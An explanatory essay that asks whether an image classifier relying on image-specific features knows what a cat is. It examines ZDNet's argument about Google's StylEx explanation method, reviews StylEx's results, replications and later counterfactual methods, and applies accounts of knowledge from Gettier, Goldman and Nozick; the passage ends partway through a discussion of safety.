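# Does an image classifier that relies on image-specific features know what a cat is?

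## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values. Engineers tune these values on example pictures instead of writing rules for what a cat looks like. Classifiers can be very accurate, but people disagree about whether a program that correctly labels a picture of a cat also knows what a cat is, partly because they disagree about what knowing a category involves.

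The technology news site ZDNet raised this question on 28 January 2022 in an article prompted by StylEx, a Google method that alters one visible property of a photograph at a time and records how a classifier's output changes. Hi-Network reposted the article without a byline as *A new experiment* (2022). *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman, Yarom and colleagues, 2021) had applied StylEx to classifiers of animals, faces, leaves and retinal scans, each at least 95 percent accurate on its test pictures. The paper remarked that the properties with the most effect on the output for a particular photograph were not the ones with the largest average effect across many photographs. ZDNet's writer inferred from this that every image has some quirk to which the classifier responds, and doubted that responding to quirks amounts to knowledge.

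The article is hedged throughout, and its writer expressly put aside the question of what knowledge is. Set out in steps, the reasoning comes to this:

1. For any given photograph, the classifier's output depends most on properties specific to that photograph.
2. Such image-specific properties may be mere artifacts, which the classifier has used to tie this picture to that label.
3. A program that really knew the likeness of a cat would respond to features common to many pictures of cats.
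4. The StylEx experiment does not make it clear that the classifier responds to any such common features.
5. The task forces a choice between two labels, and a program can complete it by associating one element of the picture, or a group of elements, with a label.
6. So it remains open whether a classifier that sorts cats from dogs knows anything about cats.

Step 1 has less support than the article suggests. The sentence ZDNet quoted from Lang and colleagues is about one photograph of a face and a program that sorts faces by perceived age. ZDNet's writer applied it to cats and dogs. Step 3 is an assumption about knowledge, which the writer presented as what anyone would expect and did not defend. The conclusion is modest, because showing that the classifier does respond to common features would remove one reason for doubt but would not by itself show that the classifier knows anything.

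### How a classifier arrives at a label

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses the example of a greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels, which becomes 2,500 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the shade of each pixel. Those numbers fix a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, just as longitude and latitude fix a point on a map. All the photographs of cats lie in a region of that space with a very complicated border, and the classifier's job is to approximate that border.

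The classifier is a network of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight that sets its influence, adds another number called the bias, and produces one output. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they start out random. Training runs the network on photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", compares each output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the border between cats and dogs is roughly in the right place, and the network also sorts most new photographs correctly.

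People label the pictures but don't tell the network which properties to use. Training favours any pattern of pixels that helps to separate one label from the other, whether it comes from the animal's ears or from the carpet. A feature is any property of an image that affects the classifier's output, whether or not people can see it. An attribute is a feature that a person can see and name. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022), Google's own account of the method, lists folded ears, slit pupils and an open mouth as attributes that affect a cat and dog classifier.

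The last step turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. The network produces one score, called a logit, for each category, and it can be any positive or negative number. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, has an example with three categories in which a picture receives the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. During training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

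The penalty keeps shrinking as the probability of the correct label rises, even after the program's answer is right. Training can therefore raise that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing which photographs the program classifies as cats, so a very confident output doesn't show that the program understands the category better.

With two labels, the probability of "cat" depends only on the cat logit minus the dog logit. If that difference is d, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If we delete "chicken" from the categories for the textbook's picture and leave the other two scores alone, the difference is 0.7. The classifier then gives "cat" a probability of 0.67, although its most probable label was previously "chicken". In this forced choice, the design assumes that every picture belongs to exactly one of the available categories, and there is no output for "neither". Logits of 10.0 and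 9.3 would give the same 0.67, so we cannot tell from the probability alone whether a picture scores high on both labels or low on both.

ZDNet's writer was right that the task requires only a way of telling cats from dogs, which is less than knowing what makes something a cat. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the network knows what a cat is, though the network could have learned more than the task requires. A child who points to the cat in a pair of pictures is also making a forced choice, and we wouldn't conclude from the format that the child doesn't know what a cat is.

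The difference between logits and probabilities also matters for the StylEx evidence. Suppose that altering the ears in a photograph lowers d by 1. If d was 6, the probability of "cat" falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. If d was 0.5, it falls from 0.62 to 0.38 and the label changes. Some effects that seem specific to single images could therefore come entirely from measuring in probabilities. Lang and colleagues used logits when they searched for attributes, which avoids the problem at that stage.

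### Four things that "image-specific" can mean

An attribute's effect on a photograph is the change in the classifier's score when someone alters only that attribute. Lang and Mosseri call the attributes with the largest effect on one photograph image-specific. Class-specific, or class-level, attributes are those with the largest effect across many photographs of a class. The same attribute can easily be both image-specific and class-specific.

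In this usage, an image-specific attribute can be common. Many cats and dogs have their mouths open in photographs, and an open mouth counts somewhat towards "dog". Over thousands of pictures the ears might matter more, but in a photograph of a yawning cat the mouth could have the largest effect. The image-specific attributes in *Explaining in Style* are of this kind, because the method chooses them for each picture from a list already compiled from many pictures.

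A feature can also be image-specific in the sense that few images contain it. *Vision gap*, an article by vision researchers that DT Next reprinted from The Conversation, gives the example of the hairless Sphynx cat. People recognise it at once, but many image-recognition systems would take it for an elephant because they rely on surface texture. A classifier trained on some pictures of Sphynxes might learn to treat bare, wrinkled skin as evidence of a cat. Hardly any other cat photographs have that feature, but it is a real property of some cats.

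In memorisation, by contrast, a network learns to label a particular training photograph in a way that doesn't help it label any other. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" might show the animal only as a grey blur behind a sofa. A large network can adjust its parameters to output "cat" for that photograph, even though it would have output "dog" if the photograph had not been in the training set.

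The last meaning of "image-specific" comes from research on attacks. An attacker can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that switches a classifier's output for one photograph of a tabby from "cat" to "dog", while a person notices no relevant change. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) classes such attacks as image-specific because they craft a different pattern for each picture. An image-agnostic attack uses the same pattern for many pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed such a pattern in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would do so, while keeping the total size of the pixel changes below a fixed limit. The final pattern changes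 the label of most pictures.

These meanings support ZDNet's doubt to very different degrees. Step 2 of the argument would look strong if the classifier had merely memorised its pictures, but it looks weak if a common attribute happens to matter most in one photograph. A person does much the same when identifying one cat by its ears and another, whose head is out of frame, by its tail. The StylEx evidence, like the yawning cat, is of this second kind. The word "quirk" in the article suggests something closer to memorisation, but the experiment as ZDNet described it does not support that.

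### Three things that "artifact" can mean

In the sciences, an artifact is a systematic pattern that comes from how people collected or processed the data rather than from the thing under study. Artifacts can enter a classifier at several points.

A feature that a classifier relies on can be an accident of the dataset. When Janelle Shane tested image-recognition programs on sheep in unusual places, they labelled sheep indoors as cats and sheep on leashes as dogs. Shane explains in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* that fur and the shapes of a kitchen may together be enough for the answer "cat". People photograph cats in kitchens, but being in a kitchen is not part of being a cat. Thomas O'Shea-Wheller of the University of Exeter says in GeekWeek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie* that a model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other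 stock photographs, but that this success will not carry over to detecting cats in the wild. In medicine, the same sort of accident can do harm. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* reports a classifier whose prediction of an abnormal chest was associated with underexposed X-rays, and another whose prediction of low haemoglobin was associated with eye makeup.

An artifact can also be a by-product of the network's own processing. Suppose one fixed, faint pattern, added to photographs of cats, makes a classifier answer "dog" for most of them. Nobody put the pattern into the dataset, and a person would see nothing doglike in it. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of such attacks, notes that a universal pattern like this depends on the target model and not on the image. It is disputed whether all such patterns are worthless as information about the world,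 and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has built a theory of artifacts around this question.

Finally, the artifact may come from the method of explanation. StylEx alters photographs with a second neural network, an image generator, by changing one of the generator's internal settings at a time. Lang and colleagues explain that a bad setting might widen the pupils in some pictures and shorten the ears in others. A viewer would then conclude that the classifier relies on pupils for one cat and on ears for the next, even though the variation came from the generator. For the same cat and dog classifier, the share of photographs whose label the researchers could flip with ten attributes ranged from 1 to 25 percent, depending on how they had found the attributes.

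ZDNet's writer meant artifacts that the classifier itself uses, so the criticism does not cover artifacts produced by the explanation method. Those artifacts could still weaken the evidence for the criticism, because an incoherent setting in the generator would make a classifier look more image-specific than it is.

The argument needs "image-specific" and "artifact" to describe the same features, and they do not. The kitchen is an artifact, but it recurs across many cat photographs. The universal pattern works on most images and has nothing to do with cats. Bare skin is rare among cats but belongs to the animal, so it is not an artifact. Since a feature can be common without being knowledge of cats, the commonalities of step 3 could at most be necessary for knowledge, not sufficient.

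### Association and knowledge

ZDNet's writer described the classifier as "associating" elements of a picture with a label, and contrasted this with knowledge in a deeper sense. The contrast is old and has more than one source.

One reason for doubt is that a system might produce a correct result without understanding what the result is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had made an image of Churchill, because, as Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) recounts, it would need to know about Churchill, lines, and sand to do so. The example applies only partly to classifiers. A cat classifier's correct answers are not a coincidence, because photographs of cats shaped its parameters, whereas Churchill had no influence on the ant's path.

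Another source is the idea that knowing a category includes knowing its place among other categories. In an example from Princeton University's *To See Like a Human*, a pigeon may peck at the right picture of a tumour without representing cancer as related to heart attack, another deadly disease. The researchers in DT Next make the same complaint about image classifiers, that training rewards whatever visual pattern leads to the correct label, while people connect a cat with its size, its biology and where it lives. This complaint fits the classifier better than the ant example does. The researchers also think the gap could perhaps be closed, for instance by training models on people's judgements of which animals resemble each other, so they do not regard learning from examples as the obstacle.

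None of this shows that association and knowledge exclude each other. Knowledge of a category might consist of enough associations, connected in the right way, or it might require something of a different kind. ZDNet's own opening example counts against a sharp division between the two. In it, an adult who is asked how she tells cats from dogs may fumble, then answer that cats appraise you from a distance while dogs jump up and lick your face. Those are associations too, and no one takes her answer as evidence that she does not know what a cat is.

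## What did the StylEx experiment show about a cat and dog classifier?

Researchers can test whether a classifier's associations hold across many photographs by changing one thing in a photograph and running the classifier again. *Explaining in Style* did this with a classifier that sorts pictures from AFHQ, a public collection of animal photographs, into cats and dogs. The classifier was a MobileNet, a compact type of neural network, and the experiment did not alter it after training.

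Each change gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the output would have changed if one aspect of the input had been different. In the paper's example, the probability of "cat" would have fallen by 10 percent if the cat's pupils had been larger. Checking this requires a picture of the same cat with only its pupils enlarged, which StylEx generates because nobody can photograph it.

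Older methods give less information. A heatmap colours the regions of a photograph that affected the output most, so it can highlight the eyes but cannot show whether their size, colour or shape mattered. Other methods gradually morph a whole cat into a dog, which changes every relevant property at once.

### How StylEx redraws a photograph

StylEx adapts StyleGAN2, an image generator from Nvidia, and consists of three networks trained together. An encoder compresses a photograph into a list of numbers. The original system used 512 numbers, according to van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, an attempt to replicate it. A generator turns the list back into a picture. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs, which trains the generator to make its pictures more realistic.

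StylEx appends the classifier's output for the photograph to the list before the generator draws anything. It then converts the extended list into a larger set of numbers, called style coordinates, which control the drawing. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property, so changing its value can change one attribute.

Training reduces the sum of four penalties:

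- The adversarial penalty is high when the discriminator recognises a picture as a fake.
- The regularisation penalty, which StyleGAN2 already had, keeps small changes in the settings from having wildly uneven effects on the picture.
- The reconstruction penalty compares the redrawn picture with the photograph in three ways: pixel by pixel, by a measure of how similar two pictures look, and by whether the encoder gives both of them nearly the same list of numbers.
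- The classifier penalty is high when the classifier's output for the redrawn picture differs from its output for the photograph.

The classifier penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p′ ln(p′/p) over the labels, where p is a label's probability for the photograph and p′ is its probability for the redrawn picture. If the photograph gets 0.90 for "cat", a redrawn picture that gets 0.85 has a penalty of 0.01, and one that gets 0.60 has a penalty of 0.31. Without this penalty, the generator could draw a convincing animal but leave out a detail the classifier relies on. Similarly, when Lang and colleagues left the classifier out of the training on retinal scans, the generator drew only scans that looked healthy.

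### How AttFind chooses attributes

Many coordinates affect the picture without affecting the classifier much, so the next step is to search for those that do. The search procedure is called AttFind. To find changes that make "dog" more probable, it goes as follows:

1. Take a set of photographs that the classifier labels "cat".
2. In each photograph, move one coordinate up by a fixed amount, redraw the picture and record the change in the dog logit. Do the same with the coordinate moved down, and repeat for every coordinate.
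3. Average each change over the photographs. Drop any coordinate for which both directions raise the average.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the photographs in which this change raised the dog logit by more than a set threshold, because the coordinate already explains them. Go back to step 3 with the remaining photographs.

The search stops when it has enough attributes or runs out of photographs. A second search starts from photographs of dogs and finds changes that make "cat" more probable.

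Because of step 5, only the first attribute in the list has the largest average effect over the whole set of photographs. Each later attribute has the largest average effect on the photographs that the earlier ones left unexplained.

The paper then describes two ways to use AttFind's list to explain the classifier's decision about a single photograph. Independent selection tries each listed attribute alone and returns those that most affect the classifier's output for that photograph. Subset selection combines attributes, adding whichever helps most at each step, and stops when the label flips. This is useful when no single change has a large effect. In the paper's example, three changes to a picture of a diseased leaf each had a small effect on the probability of "healthy", but together they flipped the label.

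### What the search found in cats and dogs

The online supplement to *Explaining in Style* shows four attributes for the cat and dog classifier: an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, the circumference of the eyes and the shape of the eyes. All four are visible features of the animal that people could recognise. In one test, participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same change. They were right 93.3 percent of the time for StylEx's top six cat and dog attributes, against 50 percent for guessing, and 65 percent of the time for coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' method. StylEx also did better on faces, but the two methods were about equal on leaves, at 91.6 and 91.0 percent.

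Other participants described each change in one to four words. In the supplement's examples, all five people who saw one animation mentioned ears, and four of the five who saw another mentioned the mouth. This agreement makes it unlikely that the top coordinates change different things in different cats.

An attribute can be easy to recognise and still have little influence on the label. To measure influence, Lang and colleagues took 1,000 random pictures for each classifier and changed up to ten of the top attributes in each picture. The table gives the percentage whose label flipped.

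| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, standard generator | AttFind, standard generator | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 1.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8 | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6 | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Perceived age | 16.9 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Perceived gender | 14.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

Wu and colleagues' method selects coordinates only by how much their values differ between the two labels, whereas AttFind tests whether the classifier responds to them. With the same kind of generator, switching to AttFind raised the share of flipped labels for cats and dogs from 1.0 to 15.7 percent. So properties that differ between cats and dogs are often not the ones that affect this classifier most. Training the generator with the classifier raised the share further, to 25.0 percent.

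Even so, cats and dogs have by far the lowest result in the last column. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals, and report that it took 40 attributes to flip the classifier's label for 94 percent of the pictures.

### How one rule produces different top attributes

ZDNet's writer read the paper's sentence about a single face and inferred that every image has a quirk. The sentence compares that face's top attributes with those that have the largest average effect. It also refers the reader to a figure of face attributes, but the quotation in Hi-Network's copy of the article omits that reference. The paper gives two examples of explaining single pictures, this face and the diseased leaf, and doesn't report how often a cat's or dog's top attributes differ from those with the largest average effect.

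The two lists overlap even for faces, with glasses and white hair appearing in both. Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the comparison with the original perceived-age model. Across 250 faces, the attributes with the most effect were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and dark or white hair. For one face, they were glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair.

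It is also easy to misread what a difference between the lists means. Suppose a classifier computes a dog score by a fixed rule:

dog score = 2 × folded ears + 1.5 × round pupils + 1 × open mouth

Each attribute runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Cat A has upright ears (0), nearly round pupils (0.9) and a closed mouth (0). Cat B has mostly folded ears (0.8), narrow pupils (0.1) and a closed mouth (0). We now raise each attribute to 1, one at a time, and record how much the dog score rises.

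| Attribute raised to 1 | Effect on cat A | Effect on cat B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded ears | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Round pupils | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Open mouth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ears matter most for cat A and the pupils for cat B. The pupils have the lowest average effect of the three attributes, so the sentence ZDNet quoted would be true of cat B. But the same rule, with the same weights, produced every number in the table. B's ears are already folded, so folding them further has little effect, while its pupils are narrow and can be widened a lot.

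We can also run AttFind on these two cats, with a threshold of 1.5. Folded ears have the largest average effect, so AttFind lists them first. They raise A's score by 2, which is above the threshold, so AttFind removes A. Only B is left, and round pupils have the largest effect on its score, at 1.35. AttFind therefore lists pupils second, ahead of the open mouth, even though the mouth has the larger average over both cats.

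Image-specific top attributes are therefore no evidence that a classifier lacks a common rule. We would have to look at the weights to find such evidence. If round pupils counted towards "dog" in one photograph and towards "cat" in another, and nothing else in the pictures accounted for the reversal, the classifier would have no stable response to pupils. Lang and colleagues reported no such reversal for cats and dogs. A real neural network does not compute a simple weighted sum, so its response to pupils could depend on the ears or the fur. The rule would then be more complicated, but it could still be the same for every picture.

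The paper contains evidence of commonalities across images, which ZDNet's writer had said were not clear. AttFind's averages measure commonality, and for this classifier it found mouths, ears and eyes. How much of the classifier's behaviour those attributes account for is still an open question, and the low flip rate is relevant to it.

### Why did it take forty attributes?

One explanation for the low flip rate is redundancy. Cats and dogs differ in their ears, eyes, muzzles, fur and much else, and a classifier that uses all of these will not change its answer when a few of them change. If the cat logit of a typical cat is 12 higher than its dog logit, and each change narrows the gap by 0.5, the gap is still 7 after ten changes and the probability of "cat" is above 0.999. The label flips only at the twenty-fifth change. A person would also still see a cat if its ears were folded and its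 pupils rounded, so a low flip rate could even count in the classifier's favour.

The results for other classifiers give this explanation some support. Sick and healthy leaves of the same plant look much alike apart from the signs of disease, and ten changes flipped the classifier's answer for 91.2 percent of them. Species of wild cat differ in more ways, and ten changes flipped the answer for only 66.7 percent. Cats and dogs differ in even more ways. But the classifiers also had different training pictures and generators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

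A less favourable explanation is that the classifier has no short rule that a person could state. Its answer would then depend on many small cues, of which ears and eyes are only the easiest to name. The supplement names four attributes, and the matching test covered six. Nobody described the rest of the forty, which might be visible properties such as muzzle length, or faint differences in texture and colour that no one would think to mention.

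Some labels may also have flipped because the generated pictures were unrealistic. A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, measured how much the overall statistics of generated pictures differed from those of real ones, and found that the difference grew with the number of attributes changed. Its models worked at a much lower resolution than the originals, so its numbers do not apply to the original experiment. Still, a picture with forty changes may no longer look much like a cat or a dog.

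A classifier can have many overlapping cues and no short formula for combining them, so redundancy is compatible with the lack of a compact rule. Neither implies that each photograph has its own quirk, because all the pictures shared one list of forty attributes. The classifier might still rely mostly on ears and eyes in some photographs and on other listed attributes in others, with little overlap, which would be a weaker version of ZDNet's worry. Comparing the combinations that Subset selection finds for many cats would show whether this is so, but the paper does not report such a comparison. Redundancy is the more natural explanation of the 25 percent, given how different the two animals look, but the experiment did not test it against the alternative.

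### What StylEx leaves out

AttFind can only partly show whether the classifier relies on common features, because it selects for them. A feature that matters in only a few photographs, such as the bare skin of a Sphynx, has a tiny average effect and may never reach the list. If a feature pushes some pictures towards "dog" and others towards "cat", the effects cancel in the average. So AttFind's results show that the classifier responds to some common features, but not that it relies mainly on them.

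StylEx is also limited to testing changes that its generator can draw. If every coordinate that alters the carpet also alters the fur, the search cannot separate their effects on the classifier. The classifier penalty reduces this problem by forcing the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output, but it does not guarantee that each one gets a separate coordinate.

StylEx also excludes features that people cannot see. Lang and colleagues wanted explanations that people could understand, so they rejected adversarial examples, whose changes usually mean nothing to a viewer. This is reasonable for an explanation tool, but it leaves a gap in the evidence about what the classifier knows. The classifier could respond to pointed ears and just as strongly to a pixel pattern that no one would notice.

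StylEx measures effects only on the classifier. Lang and colleagues describe AttFind's averages as an estimate of an average causal effect, which here means the average change in the classifier's output when the picture is altered. Lang and Mosseri warn that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". They read the open-mouth attribute as a sign that dogs are more likely than cats to have their mouths open, but this might be true only of the photographs in the collection. In the medical follow-up, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a panel of technical, medical and social experts therefore reviewed each attribute. A review of AI in medicine, *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, still lists among the follow-up's limits that its design does not support causal conclusions about health.

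### What later work confirmed and corrected

The two replications support the general method more than they support the cat and dog numbers. Van de Geijn and colleagues found the same top attributes for perceived age, and participants in their matching test did about as well as those in the original. They also asked 30 people to describe changes, including some from the original cat and dog material. Ninety percent used the word "ear" for one attribute, and 73 percent used "eye" and "mouth" for two others. But Google had released only one trained model, for faces, and no training code. Van de Geijn and colleagues wrote their own code, but when they tried it on small pictures of handwritten digits, training was unstable and sometimes failed, so they could not check the 25 and 94 percent figures for cats and dogs. In the second replication, researchers trained models on three sets of pictures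 and found the original claims supported, though people could identify the attributes only "to a certain degree".

StylEx's list of cat and dog attributes was probably incomplete. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduced DiffEx, which gets a long list of named attributes from a model that handles both pictures and text, so it does not have to discover them inside a generator. A general-purpose image generator then edits each attribute into the photographs. For a different cat and dog classifier, DiffEx found the open mouth and pointed ears that StylEx had found, as well as nose colour, whiskers, eye colour, spots and fur pattern. It also found that adding a collar made "dog" considerably more probable. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training pictures.

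The collar is a common feature that has nothing to do with what a dog is. We cannot conclude that the MobileNet relied on collars too, because DiffEx tested another network. DiffEx has a different blind spot, since it cannot find an attribute that is missing from its list. Its edits also sometimes change more than the named attribute. In a test with 35 participants and pictures of birds, people identified the changed attribute 88.4 percent of the time with DiffEx and 76.5 percent with StylEx. The test favoured DiffEx because its participants saw the name of the attribute beside the picture, while StylEx's participants saw only the edited picture.

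In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) name two basic problems that were still open: finding which of the changed features are crucial to the new label, and explaining ordinary classifiers, which tiny pixel changes can fool, without the help of a classifier hardened against such changes. Their method uses a heatmap to choose a region of the image and edits only that region. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticizes the use of image generators because they take a lot of computation, sometimes fail and can add visual artifacts. Its method names the concepts that drove the decision for each image instead of generating new images. This comes closer than StylEx to explaining each photograph individually, although a concept that matters in one photograph may also matter in others.

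An edited picture may have really acquired a property of the other category, or it may only exploit a weakness of one network. Showing the same picture to other classifiers can help distinguish the two. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* did this with tissue images edited to raise or lower the probability of a certain tumour type. The predictions of classifiers built on three other networks also shifted in the intended direction. Lang and colleagues did not report such a test for cats and dogs. Because networks can share a weakness, agreement among them would not prove that the picture had acquired the property, but disagreement would be a reason to doubt it.

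*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) points out that when an edit flips a classifier's label, this shows only that the edit changed that decision, given the edits the method could try. The edited property may not be the only cause, and the classifier may not follow the same rule on other images. This limits both ZDNet's inference and over-optimistic uses of StylEx, because a single face cannot show whether a classifier has a general rule.

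In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) add a check that StylEx lacked. Their method, DiDAE, uses a ready-made dictionary of visual components. It changes one component, draws the new picture and runs the classifier on it. It then encodes the new picture to confirm that the intended component moved in the intended direction. A flip in the classifier's answer counts as verified only if the picture passes this check, and the method ranks components by their number of verified flips. StylEx also ran the real classifier on its edited pictures, but relied on human viewers to confirm what had changed.

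Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The dictionary component most active in these photographs was named "trains", which doesn't distinguish the two. When the researchers ranked components by verified flips, one that alters the body of the car came first, as one would hope, followed by rail tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti. The pairs of pictures showed that even the name "tracks" was misleading, because the component stood for a view straight down a receding track. Retraining the classifier to ignore this component raised average accuracy across groups of pictures with and without the tracks from 96.4 to 97.2 percent. In a synthetic test with grey squares, however, an older and far slower method produced counterfactuals that were more useful for repairing the classifier.

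Bender and colleagues verified the effect of the camera's position more strictly than Lang and colleagues could verify the effect of a cat's ears. But the camera's position, though a feature of many photographs, has nothing to do with what makes a railway car a freight car. Better counterfactuals can therefore establish that a classifier uses a common feature, but a person still has to judge whether the feature belongs to the category. In this experiment, the first author made that judgement by looking at the pairs of pictures.

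## When does a correct classification count as knowledge?

Even if we knew exactly which property of a photograph made a classifier answer "cat", we would still need an account of knowledge to decide whether the classifier knew anything. A correct answer is not enough for knowledge, since a program that prints "cat" for every picture labels every cat picture correctly. People can also be right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Edmund Gettier, in which Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and no idea where his friend Brown is. Smith concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it.

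Since Gettier's 1963 paper, philosophers have proposed many accounts of what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. Several don't require the knower to state any reasons, so they are the natural ones to apply to a classifier. They all require a belief, so for now we can treat the answer "cat" as the belief that the picture shows a cat and see whether it meets the other conditions. This works better for confident answers than for near ties, because the classifier has to give a label even at a probability of 0.51, where a person would say they couldn't tell.

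Two cases help compare the accounts. In the pupil case, a classifier correctly labels a close-up of a cat because of its slit pupils, a feature it learned to respond to in training. No other picture in the batch shows this feature, because the other cats are asleep, facing away or too distant. In the sofa case, the classifier correctly labels a cat because the animal is on a sofa. Many cats but few dogs were on sofas in its training pictures. The sofa is the more common of the two features.

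### Telling a cat from the alternatives

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, drew on an old sense of "know" that means telling things apart, as when Hamlet knows a hawk from a handsaw. His best-known example is Henry, who points out a barn to his son while driving through the countryside. It is a real barn and Henry sees it clearly. But the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look the same from the road, and Henry would have called any of them a barn. Goldman thought we would deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, although his eyesight and evidence are as good as they would be elsewhere.

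On this account, a person knows that something is a barn only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which it is not a barn. If every alternative were relevant, Henry would also have to rule out that he is dreaming. Goldman did not settle which alternatives are relevant. He leaned towards the view that the meaning of "know" does not fix a single list, and that speakers tend to consider alternatives that are likely, that resemble the actual situation, or that someone has just mentioned.

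Goldman first considered a stricter condition, that no relevant alternative would have led to the same belief. He rejected it because it gives the wrong result in the following case. Oscar sees Dack, a dachshund, in a field and believes that he is seeing a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake one for a dog because he confuses wolves with German shepherds. The stricter condition therefore implies that Oscar doesn't know Dack is a dog. This is absurd, because Oscar recognises Dack by his long body, small size and droopy ears, which wolves don't have.

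Goldman therefore counted an alternative against a belief only if it is a "perceptual equivalent" of the actual situation. It must lead to the same belief through an experience that matches the actual one in every respect that helped to cause the belief. The experiences can differ in other respects. Suppose Judy and her twin Trudy have different eyebrows, and Sam sees the difference but has never learned to tell them apart by it. Trudy can still be a perceptual equivalent of Judy for Sam.

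The sofa case has the same structure. If a dog replaces the cat on the sofa, nearly all of the animal's pixels change, and the network receives them, but it still answers "cat" because the sofa that produced the answer is still there. The dog is a perceptual equivalent of the cat, and a relevant one wherever dogs lie on sofas, so the classifier does not know that the picture shows a cat. In the pupil case, the classifier passes the test as long as dogs are the only alternative, because a dog would have round pupils and the pupils produced the answer.

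Red foxes complicate the pupil case because they have slit pupils like a cat's. If foxes are a relevant alternative, and a fox's pupils would have produced the same answer, the classification doesn't count as knowledge in that case either. Whether it counts can therefore depend on which alternatives are relevant, even if the network and the photograph stay the same.

The number of other pictures that share the feature does not affect these verdicts. Oscar recognises Dack by features that most dogs lack. Wolves lack them too, so Oscar's tendency to mistake wolves for dogs does not undermine his knowledge that Dack is a dog. Similarly, a classifier that mistook foxes for ordinary cats could still know that a flat-faced Persian is a cat if its answer depended on the flat face.

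Goldman concluded that surface properties are enough for knowledge if no relevant alternative shares them. He was writing about human perception. The light that reaches us from a dog depends on the surface of its body, and an object could have that surface on one side without being a dog. His conclusion is relevant to the similar objection that a classifier responds only to an animal's surface and not to its being a cat.

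Goldman also required the tendency to form the belief to have an appropriate origin. Suppose a blow to the head makes Sam identify Judy by a mole, and Judy happens to develop such a mole the same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that Sam would know that it was Judy when he saw her. He tentatively suggested that the tendency should come from experience with objects. Training on labelled photographs arguably meets this condition, whether the classifier learns to rely on sofas or on cats' pupils.

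### Sensitivity, safety and ability

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. He applied this test while holding fixed the method the person used to form the belief. He also required that the person would still have held the belief in slightly different circumstances in which it was true, a condition philosophers often call adherence.

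The answer based on the sofa is not sensitive, because if the cat had jumped down before the photograph, the classifier would still have answered "cat" to the empty sofa. The answer based on the pupil is sensitive if, without the cat, the camera would have photographed a dog or a cushion.

However, a classifier that relies on the sofa does better on adherence than one that relies on pupils alone. If the cat had blinked, or if dim light had widened its pupils, the pupil classifier would have missed it, while the sofa classifier would still have been right. Of these accounts, adherence comes closest to penalising image-specific features, but it penalises only dependence on a cue that could easily have been missing. Relying on a Sphynx's bare skin would avoid the penalty, because the skin would still be visible if the cat blinked. A classifier can also avoid it by falling back on ears or muzzle,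 as the cat and dog classifier in the StylEx experiment probably could.

Sensitivity excludes some things that people seem to know. We would ordinarily say a woman knows her cat is not a perfect robot replica. But if it were one, she would still believe it wasn't, so her belief is not sensitive. Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard proposed safety instead. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Since no such robots are around, the woman's belief is safe.

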